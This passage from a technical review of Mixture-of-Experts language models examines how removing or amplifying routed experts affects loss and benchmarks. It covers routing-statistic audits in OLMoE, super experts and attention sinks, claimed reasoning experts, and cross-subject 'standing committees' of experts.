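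If the small and large models behave alike, the two studies suggest that DeepSeekMoE's highest-scoring routed experts are hard to replace with lower-ranked ones, and that predictions get only slightly worse on average when just the top routed expert runs alongside the shared experts. The shared experts are a large part of why the loss is so small. The studies don't show that one routed expert contributes as much as six, because neither measured how much the six contribute.

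### Running fewer experts in later models

Engineers have since tried similar reductions in other models, mainly to save computation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models*, found that in very large models with many small experts, running fewer experts per token reduced performance only slightly, but cutting the total number of experts reduced it severely. This would be expected if each token needs only a few experts but different tokens need different ones.

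How few experts a model can run with depends on how it was trained. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares small 256-expert models trained with different numbers of active experts. One model started with two active experts and another with one, and both later moved to four. Both had a perplexity of about 12.4 when five experts ran. With only two, the first model's perplexity was 13.93 and the second's was 25.48. So two models that perform equally well with five experts can differ greatly in how much they depend on the lower-ranked ones. The figures come from a single random seed, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

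Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, identified a flaw in how researchers usually run this test. Their main model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has one shared expert and 256 routed experts per layer, eight of them active. The eight highest softmax scores add up to 0.182 on average, and the model divides each score by their sum so that the weights total 1, which multiplies the scores by about 5.5. When only four experts run, they receive all the weight that eight used to share, so the rescaling itself can cause some of the performance loss, as it can when a researcher masks a single expert.

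Their remedy is to run the top *k* experts but divide by the sum of the top *m* scores:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } m} p_j} \quad\text{for each expert } i \text{ in the top } k$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the intact model scored 81.65 per cent. With four experts, it lost 4.65 points under the usual rescaling (*m* = 4) and 0.35 points with *m* = 16, a loss too small for the test to distinguish from no loss. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions, the losses were 6.6 and 0.6 points. A model eleven times larger also lost little when only five of its ten active experts ran, with suitable rescaling. DeepSeekMoE does not rescale its weights, so this particular problem does not affect the one-expert result in *MoE Lens*.

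A different finding does affect it. Chen and Yao measured both perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, and the two disagreed about which setting was best:

| Active experts | Scores in the divisor (*m*) | Change in perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | | 81.65% |
| 6 | 6 | +4.08% | 79.05% |
| 6 | 8 | −1.61% | 80.55% |
| 6 | 16 | +1.81% | 82.40% |
| 6 | 256 | +356% | 54.20% |

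When perplexity rose by 4 per cent, the exam score fell by 2.6 points, and even the setting with the best perplexity lost 1.1 points. The 5 per cent reported for DeepSeekMoE could therefore come with a noticeable loss on particular tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues tested only next-token prediction.

Chen and Yao went no lower than four active experts, whereas the OLMoE experiment in the next section goes down to one. They also ran a control with eight experts chosen at random, which raised perplexity from 6.64 to 117.39. Keeping the router's eight choices but weighting them equally raised it only to 9.95. Random experts may be worse than no experts, so the control is no substitute for a run with none. But it shows that the choice of experts matters a great deal in a model where the top expert's average score of 0.046 is only about a quarter of the total for the eight.

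## OLMoE: removing up to seven of eight active experts

OLMoE allows a harsher test than DeepSeekMoE because it has no shared experts that keep running when a researcher removes the routed ones. In two experiments on OLMoE, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, Engmann and colleagues tested whether common routing statistics predict which active expert a prediction depends on, and measured how the loss changed as they removed more of a layer's active experts.

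### Do routing statistics predict which expert matters?

Engineers who prune a model usually rank its experts by statistics collected while it processes ordinary text. Engmann and colleagues tested four of these: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of the expert's output, how much its activations vary, and its average routing weight when it is active. They count a statistic as valid if, among the experts active at a token, removing those with higher values does more damage.

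For each combination of statistic, layer and model, they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position they ranked the active routed experts by the statistic, then measured how the loss changed when they set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, and separately when they did the same to the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic identifies the experts that matter most to the loss, the first change should tend to be larger. They tested five layers each in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, an older Alibaba model that runs four of its 60 routed experts plus a shared expert. With four statistics, this gave 60 combinations, or cells.

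They express each result as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two loss changes divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A cell had to pass a *t*-test at *p* < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 cells of each model. It also had to pass a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, so that a few extreme tokens alone could not produce a positive result.

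None of the 60 cells passed, and every *d* was below 0.23. As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by the routing weight each had received at that token. This gave one positive result, in OLMoE's last layer, with *d* = 0.231 and *p* = 0.0013 against a threshold of 0.01. An engineer could not use this weight to decide in advance which experts to delete, because the router computes it only when the token arrives.

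Engmann and colleagues argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power, since it found an effect with the same number of positions. But the contrast between the control and the 60 cells is weaker than it looks. The control's Wilcoxon test gave *p* = 0.019, which misses the 0.01 threshold. Among the 60 cells, the variation of activations in Qwen's last layer had a *d* of 0.222 and passed the *t*-test, but they rejected it because its Wilcoxon *p* was 0.036. Applying the corrected thresholds to both tests would reject both the control and the Qwen result, while allowing 0.05 for the Wilcoxon test would accept them both. With 200 positions, the measured *d* must be about 0.22 to reach *p* < 0.0025, so the audit would usually miss a true effect of 0.15.

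They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as one would expect if there were no effect. That description fits routing frequency and average routing weight, but output size had a positive effect in 14 of its 15 cells, with an average *d* of about 0.065. Fifteen coin tosses would give 14 or more heads about once in 2,000 tries, although the cells may not be independent and output size is the most favorable of four statistics. The average *d* for per-token routing weight was only slightly higher, at 0.079. Output size may therefore be related to an expert's importance, but far too weakly to show which of two active experts matters more at a given token.

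### Where the prediction breaks down

The statistics do predict how much an expert changes its own layer's output. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each expert by multiplying its routing weight by the size of its output and summing the products over a sample of text. They also measured how far the layer's output moved when they removed the expert and let the router choose a replacement. In four models, including OLMoE, the two methods usually agreed on about 95 per cent of the experts to prune. Engmann and colleagues likewise found that removing experts with higher routing weights moved the residual stream further in OLMoE and Qwen.

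An expert can add a large vector to the residual stream with little effect on the prediction. In Qwen, from layer 6 onwards, experts that moved the residual stream further also tended to have more influence on the next-token scores, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.39. In OLMoE, this relationship became strong only in the last layer.

Noise is another possible reason for the negative result. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, tried to measure the importance of every expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by masking random halves of the experts in 2,000 pairs of runs and comparing the losses. When he split the data in two and ranked the experts separately on each part, the two lists of the top 64 shared 16.7 experts on average, against 16.0 expected by chance. A statistic can't reliably predict rankings this noisy. Masking half the experts is much more disruptive than removing one,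 so this doesn't directly explain the audit's result, but it shows how hard it is to measure the importance of a single expert.

### From one expert removed to seven

In the second experiment, Engmann and colleagues removed active experts from one OLMoE layer at a time, starting with the expert with the highest routing weight and continuing in descending order. They used 500 token positions for each combination of layer and number of experts removed, and left the remaining experts' weights unchanged. After seven removals, only the lowest-weighted of the eight experts was left. Its weight can be at most one eighth, so the layer added very little.

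The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats. OLMoE's layers are numbered from 0 to 15.

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| Layer 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Layer 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Layer 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Layer 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
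| Layer 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which is an increase in perplexity of about 9 per cent. In layer 15, the last, removing two experts raised perplexity by 17 per cent and removing seven raised it by 54 per cent. Engmann and colleagues did not test layers 10 to 14, so it is unclear whether the effect grows gradually after layer 9 or only at the end.

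These averages hide large differences between tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But at the worst 5 per cent of positions in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell to a fourteenth of its original value or less. The pattern is milder in the earlier layers. In layer 9, this probability at least halved at the worst 5 per cent of positions.

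### What this means for the two positions

The expert with the highest routing weight is rarely necessary. Removing it from one layer reduced performance by at most 0.03 nats in layers 0 to 9, and in layer 15 the reduction was about a fifth of that from removing seven experts. This is consistent with the claim in *MoE Lens* that the top expert can stand in for the rest, because an expert can be sufficient without being necessary. Engmann and colleagues always removed the top expert first, so they never tested it as the only remaining expert.

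In the earlier layers, however, most of the active experts together are no more necessary than the top expert alone. If removing nearly all of a single early layer's active experts at a token has little effect, the result does not support the idea that performance depends on either a dominant expert or a group within that layer.

The experts in layer 15 look more like a group. Each of the first five removals added between 0.06 and 0.08 nats, close to what we would expect if the experts' contributions were additive. However, the published averages can't rule out that each token has one important expert, because they could look the same if that expert's rank differed from token to token.

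Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, provide independent evidence that the choice of experts matters mainly at a minority of tokens. They took correct solutions that models had written to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 other sets of experts in place of the router's choice in one layer, all of the same size and drawn from its higher-scoring experts, and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next. In OLMoE's last layer, the alternative sets gave that token an average probability above 90 per cent at about half the positions, where the choice made almost no difference. At the 15 per cent of positions where the alternatives averaged 50 per cent or less, the router's own choice gave 57.3 per cent and the best set tried gave 78.1 per cent. Picking the best of many sets exaggerates what a better router could achieve,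 but the spread shows that these predictions depend heavily on which experts run.

Yoon and colleagues also found this in the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At the model's uncertain tokens, the best set of experts tried in that layer beat the router's choice by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 20.4 in the last layer. Early experts are therefore not interchangeable at every token, even if they look so on average.

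Single experts can also matter a great deal on particular prompts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a test of a specially designed model on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Disabling the top-weighted expert of one layer reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. This is one of the strongest cases among selected prompts, so it is weak evidence of how common such experts are.

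### Why removing seven experts can do so little

Engmann and colleagues attribute the small effects in the early layers to redundancy. But they removed at most seven of the eight active experts, and the remaining expert has a low weight that does not increase to make up for the others. It seems unlikely that this expert usually does what all eight would do together. Removing all eight would help test the explanation. A sharp rise in loss would point to redundancy, while a small rise would mean that the prediction hardly depended on this layer's experts.

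*OLMoE* (2024), in which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the model, had instead reported two findings as signs of little redundancy: few pairs of experts in a layer tended to run on the same tokens, and many experts favored particular kinds of text. Neither finding rules out redundancy, because two experts can run on different tokens and still be able to replace each other.

Later layers may also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in ordinary language models. After the researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's output changed and made up for part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from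 the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model makes its prediction. Compensation would explain why OLMoE's last layer is the most sensitive, since only this normalization comes after it.

A simpler explanation is that early experts add very little to the residual stream. In OLMoE, removing one expert moved the residual stream by an average of 0.0041 in layer 0 and 0.1697 in layer 15, about 41 times as far. Engmann and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain the last layer, because the movement grows by a similar factor in Qwen, where the routing weight does not predict importance in the last layer. But that comparison is about how well the routing weight predicts importance. They did not repeat the progressive removal in Qwen, so its last layer may be just as sensitive as OLMoE's.

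Damage would grow with depth whether later layers compensate for the removed experts or the experts' updates are small. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could remove the experts while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. If the loss then rose sharply, those layers must have been compensating, and if it still barely changed, the experts had contributed little to the prediction.

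### One layer at a time

The small increases in loss in early layers come from changing one layer at one token, with every earlier token intact. If the effects added up, removing seven experts in all six tested layers at once would raise the loss by 0.70 nats and double perplexity. The combined effect may be larger, because the other layers could be compensating when only one is changed.

Models cannot do without experts in every layer at once. In two small models built for *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), switching off the experts raised perplexity from about 34 to 495 in one and to 847 in the other. When fewer experts are removed, the depth pattern seen in OLMoE also appears elsewhere. *EAT* (2026) reports that layers 0 to 23 of a model needed an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 active experts, while layers 24 to 30 needed nearly all of theirs. In very large models, Yang and colleagues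 measured an average drop in performance of about 7.5 per cent with two active experts per layer, and less than 1 per cent with an average of 3.3.

The depth pattern varies between models, though. In *LExI*, Chitty-Venkata, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) fed random vectors into each layer and measured how much its output changed when fewer experts ran. The later layers were more sensitive in Mixtral, the early ones in Qwen1.5-MoE, and both the first and the last in OLMoE. The result for OLMoE's first layer seems to conflict with that layer's tiny effect on the loss. But random vectors may not resemble the ones the layer receives from real text, and a change in a layer's output does not necessarily change the model's prediction.

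### Why different pruning rules can look equally good

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning succeeds because almost any early experts can be removed without harm, not because the statistics identify dispensable ones. If removing any expert barely raises the loss, selecting experts by frequency, by output size or at random will appear to work. Average loss makes these rules look even more alike, because large increases on a few tokens have little effect on the average.

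This explanation leaves out one advantage of the statistics. Suppose that removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 nats at each token where it runs, and that one runs on 20 per cent of tokens and the other on 2 per cent. Averaged over all tokens, removing the first raises the loss by 0.002 nats and removing the second by 0.0002. Ranking the experts by frequency would correctly show which is less harmful to prune, but it would fail the audit, which compares experts only at tokens where both are active.

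The rules also produce different results when engineers remove many experts from every layer and test the model on tasks. Liu and colleagues pruned a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using general web text to score them. Ranking by frequency and ranking by average output size led to almost the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests, 73.2 and 72.7 per cent. On programming problems, the model pruned by frequency scored zero, while the model pruned by output size scored 86.8 per cent, close to the intact model's 87.1.

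In Jha's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 89 per cent of a set of programming problems when intact, and about as many after he removed half its experts with the REAP method, using mostly code as sample text. When he removed a random half instead, it solved 31 per cent, even though its perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82. Engmann and colleagues could have missed damage of this kind, because they measured only next-token loss on Wikipedia text, in models with at most 16 billion parameters. No direct reply to the audit or replication of it seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

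## The few experts whose removal breaks the whole model

Removing most of a layer's active experts at one token barely hurts OLMoE's performance, but removing just two or three experts out of thousands makes some other models collapse. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues call these few experts super experts. Their function has little to do with any particular task, though at first they look like the dominant experts of the one-expert position.

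### Finding them

Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B maps the token's vector to 768 internal channels. Its last matrix, the down-projection, then maps those channels back to a vector with 2,048 coordinates, the size of the residual stream. A few experts sometimes produce an enormous value in one of these coordinates.

Su and colleagues run sample text through the model and first look for the layers in which such values enter the residual stream. For every expert in those layers they record *a*, the largest absolute value that its down-projection ever produces. An expert counts as super if

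$$a > P_{99.5} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}$$

where *P* is the 99.5th percentile of the recorded values and *a*-max is the largest of them. The rule picks out three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one in Mixtral 8x7B and ten in the much larger DeepSeek-R1, where five of the ten are shared experts. The exact thresholds matter little. In the three smaller models the count stays the same for any percentile from 95 to 99.9 and any fraction from 0.07 to 0.1.

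### From one large value to the attention of every later token

The process begins at the first token of a text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routers give the super experts exceptionally high scores for this token but spread their scores more evenly for other tokens. One unusually influential weight in each super expert's down-projection then produces the extreme value. The three super experts are in layers 1, 2 and 3, and these weights all write to coordinate 940, so the value builds up layer by layer.

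Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why so few tokens set this off. They studied ordinary models, whose feed-forward networks are built like experts. For the affected coordinates, they found that the network's output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where *x* is the token's normalized vector, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token whose cosine with *s* is 0.8 gets 64 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.1.

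The layer adds this output to the residual stream, where it becomes a massive activation, a coordinate thousands of times larger than typical. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers change such coordinates by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their size. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

In the middle layers, the massive activation changes what attention receives. Before each attention part, the model rescales the token's vector to a standard length. Suppose one of the 2,048 coordinates has size 1,000 and the rest have size 1. Rescaling reduces the large one to about 45 and the others to about 0.045, which removes nearly everything that distinguished this token from others. Attention in every middle layer therefore receives almost the same vector for the first token, whatever the text.

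An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens up to that point, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The first token's key points in much the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it gets a large weight regardless of content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output. The sink therefore allows a head to add very little at tokens where its output wouldn't be useful, which would otherwise be difficult because the weights must sum to one.

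When Su and colleagues removed Qwen's three super experts, attention to the first token (the attention sink) fell by roughly 90 per cent or more across the layers. The order of events in other models fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear before the sink in two of three ordinary models and together with it in the third.

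Sun and colleagues, however, changed how models normalize their vectors and found that attention sinks can survive without massive activations. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. But a model trained in the usual way comes to rely on both, much as a trained DeepSeekMoE relies on its shared expert even though a model trained without one does nearly as well. It is unproven that the missing sink ruins the output. Removing the super experts changes everything that later layers receive from the first token, and Su and colleagues did not restore the sink by other means to see whether the model recovered.

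### What fails without them

To measure the damage, Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of random experts, drawn either from the whole model or from the same layers as the super experts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. All figures except perplexity are percentages of correct answers.

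| Test | Intact | Three super experts removed | Three random experts removed from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.72 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.6 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| MATH-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.9 | 0 | 41.9 |

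The last column shows that removing just any three early experts does not cause this damage. Output size alone does not explain it either, because the three last-layer experts in Qwen also produce extreme values, yet removing them has almost no effect.

The random experts are still not an ideal comparison, because many of them probably never run on the first token, and half of the super experts in DeepSeek-R1 are shared experts that run on every token. A stricter control would remove other experts that process the first token. But the gap in Qwen is so large that a better control seems unlikely to close it.

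DeepSeek-R1 failed just as badly. Without its ten super experts, it solved 4 per cent of MATH-500 and none of the AIME problems, although its perplexity was only 5.18, compared with 3.36 after random removals in the same layers. Average loss therefore understates the damage here. Both models repeated themselves. DeepSeek-R1 began a sentence about the problem, then printed "the" over and over, while Qwen restated the question in fluent paragraphs until it ran out of space.

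The three models that Su and colleagues tested without long reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral, kept more of their ability. They lost between 22 and 27 per cent of their average accuracy over nine tests, most of them multiple choice. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions, they lost between 53 and 74 per cent. Su and colleagues removed only one expert from Mixtral, and it may be the one that Dixit and colleagues found to dominate the model's second layer.

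Removing super experts may hurt GSM8K more because long answers are easier to disrupt than multiple-choice ones, rather than because these experts specialize in mathematics. Su and colleagues stress mathematical reasoning, but programming scores also fell to zero in the reasoning test.

Su and colleagues suggest that the models repeat themselves because they can no longer recognize where a text should end. Wesel (2025) reports nearly the opposite in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, after setting a single weight to zero in each of Qwen's three super experts. This destroyed coherent text, but at normal sampling settings the model often ended its message at once, because the end marker had become more probable. The example answers full of repeated symbols appeared only when sampling was set to be unusually random. The form of the failure seems to depend on the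 setup, and the super experts' proposed role in ending texts is doubtful. The experiment also shows that the part the model cannot do without may be far smaller than an expert, so most of what a super expert computes could be dispensable.

Models differ in how much they depend on a few experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing both super experts raised perplexity from 6.31 to 10.75, a much smaller rise than in Qwen. All the Mixture-of-Experts models that Wesel tested produced extreme values, but only Qwen's models stopped producing coherent text when Wesel set the suspected weights to zero. Wesel suspects that Qwen's method of load balancing during training is the cause, but has not tested this.

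### Needed for every subject, specialized in none

Su and colleagues repeated the search with English web text, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics and computer code, and found the same experts each time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also found the same three experts using legal documents and medical conversations. Later training does not change which experts these are, since the three are the same in four versions of the model, from the base model to the one trained for long reasoning.

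The mechanism explains this stability. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so when an expert does its important work on the first token of a text, its input does not depend on whether the rest is French or algebra.

Arithmetic thus depends on super experts, but so do other tasks, and nothing suggests that super experts do any arithmetic. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would mistake a super expert for a dominant arithmetic expert. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as working like extra fixed parameters of the model. If that is right for super experts, replacing one with a constant vector at the first token should reduce performance only a little. This would not work for an expert that calculated sums, because its output would have to change with the numbers.

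Super experts can also distort experiments on other topics. They do their important work on a single token per text, so they can look unimportant when judged by how often they run. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, attribute the poor results of frequency-based pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, likewise used pruning to show that models adapted to a task through their prompts depend on some rarely used experts, a dependence that usage counts had not revealed.

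The opposite mistake is also possible. Engmann and colleagues left all earlier tokens intact, so the first token kept its massive activation. Their audit was therefore very unlikely to detect the super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, or any that OLMoE may have.

### Two experts for reasoning?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* that a few "cognitive experts" organize the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and that strengthening two of them makes the models reason better.

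To find these experts, they had each model solve the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and recorded which experts ran at every token. Both models print a special marker before they start to reason and another when they finish. For a marker *t* and an expert *E*, Wang and colleagues calculate

$$\text{nPMI}(t,E) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(E \mid t)}{p(E)}}{-\log_2 p(t,E)}$$

where *p*(*E*) is the share of all tokens on which the expert runs, *p*(*E* | *t*) is its share at the marker, and *p*(*t*, *E*) is the share of all tokens that are the marker and use the expert. The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never coincide. An expert's final score is its value for the opening marker minus its values for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach.

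The measure gives higher scores to experts that run at a marker but rarely elsewhere. In 30 answers of 10,000 tokens each, with one opening marker per answer, an expert that runs at all 30 markers and only 30 other tokens scores 0.92 for the opening marker. An expert that also runs at all 30 markers but is active on one token in 32, the average for DeepSeek-R1, scores 0.38. The method therefore favors experts that are almost idle during the reasoning itself. These experts could still influence the reasoning, because later tokens can attend to the marker, but the method selects them using the same kind of routing count as the 2024 studies.

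In DeepSeek-R1 the top two were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. Whenever the router selected one of them, Wang and colleagues multiplied its routing weight by 64. They chose this multiplier and the number of experts by trying combinations on AIME 2024, so the gain on that test is partly a product of the search, and AIME 2025 is a fairer test. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after amplification, first with one answer per problem and then averaged over 16 sampled answers.

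| Model and test | One answer per problem | Average of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

Each test has 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points means three more correct answers. When the model answers each problem 16 times, the four changes in score average 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect. Chance in the single answers seems a better explanation, since unmodified Qwen3-235B scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2025 with one answer per problem and 82.7 per cent averaged over 16.

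The controls are not enough to support the claim. Wang and colleagues amplified two random experts by the same range of multipliers, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed between 63.3 and 76.7 per cent, below the best results for the selected pair. But the selected pair's accuracy rose and fell with the multiplier, from 70.0 to 83.3 to 73.3 per cent for multipliers of 2, 4 and 8, and the random experts may not have run as often or on the same tokens. When they rescaled the layer's weights to sum to one after the amplification, the gain on AIME 2025 disappeared. On the GPQA science questions, amplifying the selected pair raised the chemistry score by 0.9 points, lowered physics by 2.4 and left biology unchanged.

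Even a large and reliable gain would not show that the ability to reason resides in the two experts. Amplification raises a routing weight of 0.125 to 8, which is eight times the normal total for all active experts together. This is far outside anything that occurred in training, and so large an increase could start or prolong reasoning that other parts of the model carry out. To locate the ability, Wang and colleagues would have to remove the pair and find that reasoning suffers much more than other tasks do. They report no such removal, and they call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct. Neither of their two experts in DeepSeek-R1 is among the ten whose removal left that model unable to solve any AIME problem.

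## The same few experts across subjects

Super experts are used in every subject, but their important effect is on a single token of each text. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that in each layer a few routed experts receive most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They call such a group a standing committee. (This is not the team that proposed the cognitive experts.) If they are right, law and algebra depend largely on the same experts, and subject-specific experts play a minor part.

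### How to identify a committee

Wang and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine groups, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. They ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the router's scores in every layer, by default only at the last token of each question. For each group, they ranked the experts by average routing weight. An expert became a candidate if it was among the top *k* in more than 80 per cent of the groups, or at least eight of the nine.

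Each candidate then has an average rank across the groups and a variance in rank, and lower is better for both. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Suppose expert A has an average rank of 1.5 and a variance of 1.0, B has 3 and 0.2, and C has 4 and 1.5. C drops out because A beats it on both. A and B both stay, because A has the better average rank and B has the lower variance.

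This last step keeps committees small even when the subjects share many experts. If one expert ranks first in all nine groups, it outranks all the others and is the committee's only member, as in OLMoE's first layer. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts were the top six for all nine groups, but only four are on the committee.

Before ranking the experts, Wang and colleagues check that questions within a group have routing scores more similar to each other than to those of the nearest other group, and they drop groups that are not distinct enough. A group can pass this check only if routing differs by subject to some degree, which is in some tension with the conclusion.

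### Overlap and concentration

Wang and colleagues measure how many experts two groups share with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both top-*k* sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two groups therefore typically share seven or all eight of their top experts, whereas two random sets would share one.

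The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the experts share the routing weight. It is 0 if all have the same amount and close to 1 if one expert has nearly all of it. The values are very high, mostly because of how the models are designed. If exactly *k* of *E* experts share the weight equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is already 1 − *k*/*E*.

| Model | Average Jaccard similarity | Average Gini coefficient | Gini coefficient if *k* experts share equally |
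|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The Gini coefficient therefore adds little evidence beyond the Jaccard similarity. Qwen3 has the highest coefficient, and Wang and colleagues infer from this that larger pools of experts make a small core more dominant. But Qwen3 runs 8 of 128 experts while OLMoE runs 8 of 64, and that smaller share is enough to produce Qwen3's higher coefficient.

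The same arithmetic applies to the committees' share of the routing weight. In the layers that Wang and colleagues highlight, committees have two to five members and hold up to 70.5 per cent of the weight, though the full list also includes many committees of one. The highest share belongs to four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs six routed experts per token. If all six had equal weight, any four would hold 66.7 per cent. In Qwen3, the largest committee has five members and holds 67.0 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for five equal experts out of eight. The committee members recur across subjects, but they hardly dominate the other active experts.

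The committees are also not very stable. When Wang and colleagues had OLMoE select six experts instead of eight, only 39 per cent of the original committee members remained. With four experts, 17 per cent remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30 per cent did. Some of this turnover may come from the rule for choosing committee members, since a small change in an expert's rank or variance can add or remove a member.

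### The subject or the last token?

Reading the router only at the last token could inflate the overlap, because prompts on different subjects may all end with the same token. Wang and colleagues do not publish their prompt, but the usual MMLU format lists four options and ends with the word "Answer" and a colon. If they used that format, they compared how the router handles the same colon after different questions. Routing depends heavily on token identity, as the OpenMoE study found in 2024, so the overlap could be high even if other tokens in the question went to experts that specialize in the subject. The model also has to produce one of four letters at that point, whatever the subject.

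Other results for OLMoE support this explanation. Its developers counted expert use over all tokens and did find experts that favored scientific papers or code. With balanced routing, each of the 64 experts in a layer would receive about 1.6 per cent of the weight over ordinary text, but at the last token of the MMLU questions, one expert in the first layer received 21.5 per cent. A balanced model can show such a concentration when only one kind of token is measured, so this result gives little support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that load balancing works against the way these models naturally organize themselves.

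The shared top eight could also be specialists of a narrower kind. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects like biology. An expert that helps state the answer to a multiple-choice question would rank high in all nine groups.

The experts a model uses at the end of a prompt may also be a poor guide to the ones it uses afterward. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava, 2026) counted which experts a Qwen model used while it read, reasoned about and answered 878 requests to translate computer code. Many experts ran in all three phases, but some ran mainly during the reasoning and others mainly during the answer.

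Wang and colleagues look at other tokens in a case study. They count a token as linked to a committee expert if it repeatedly activates that expert in at least three subject groups. They found links for words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", but rarely for chemical symbols and financial jargon. They conclude that committees handle reasoning and grammar and that other experts handle specialized knowledge. However, a chemical symbol seldom appears in three subject groups, so it is unlikely to meet the threshold whichever experts process it.

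### Committees on ordinary web text

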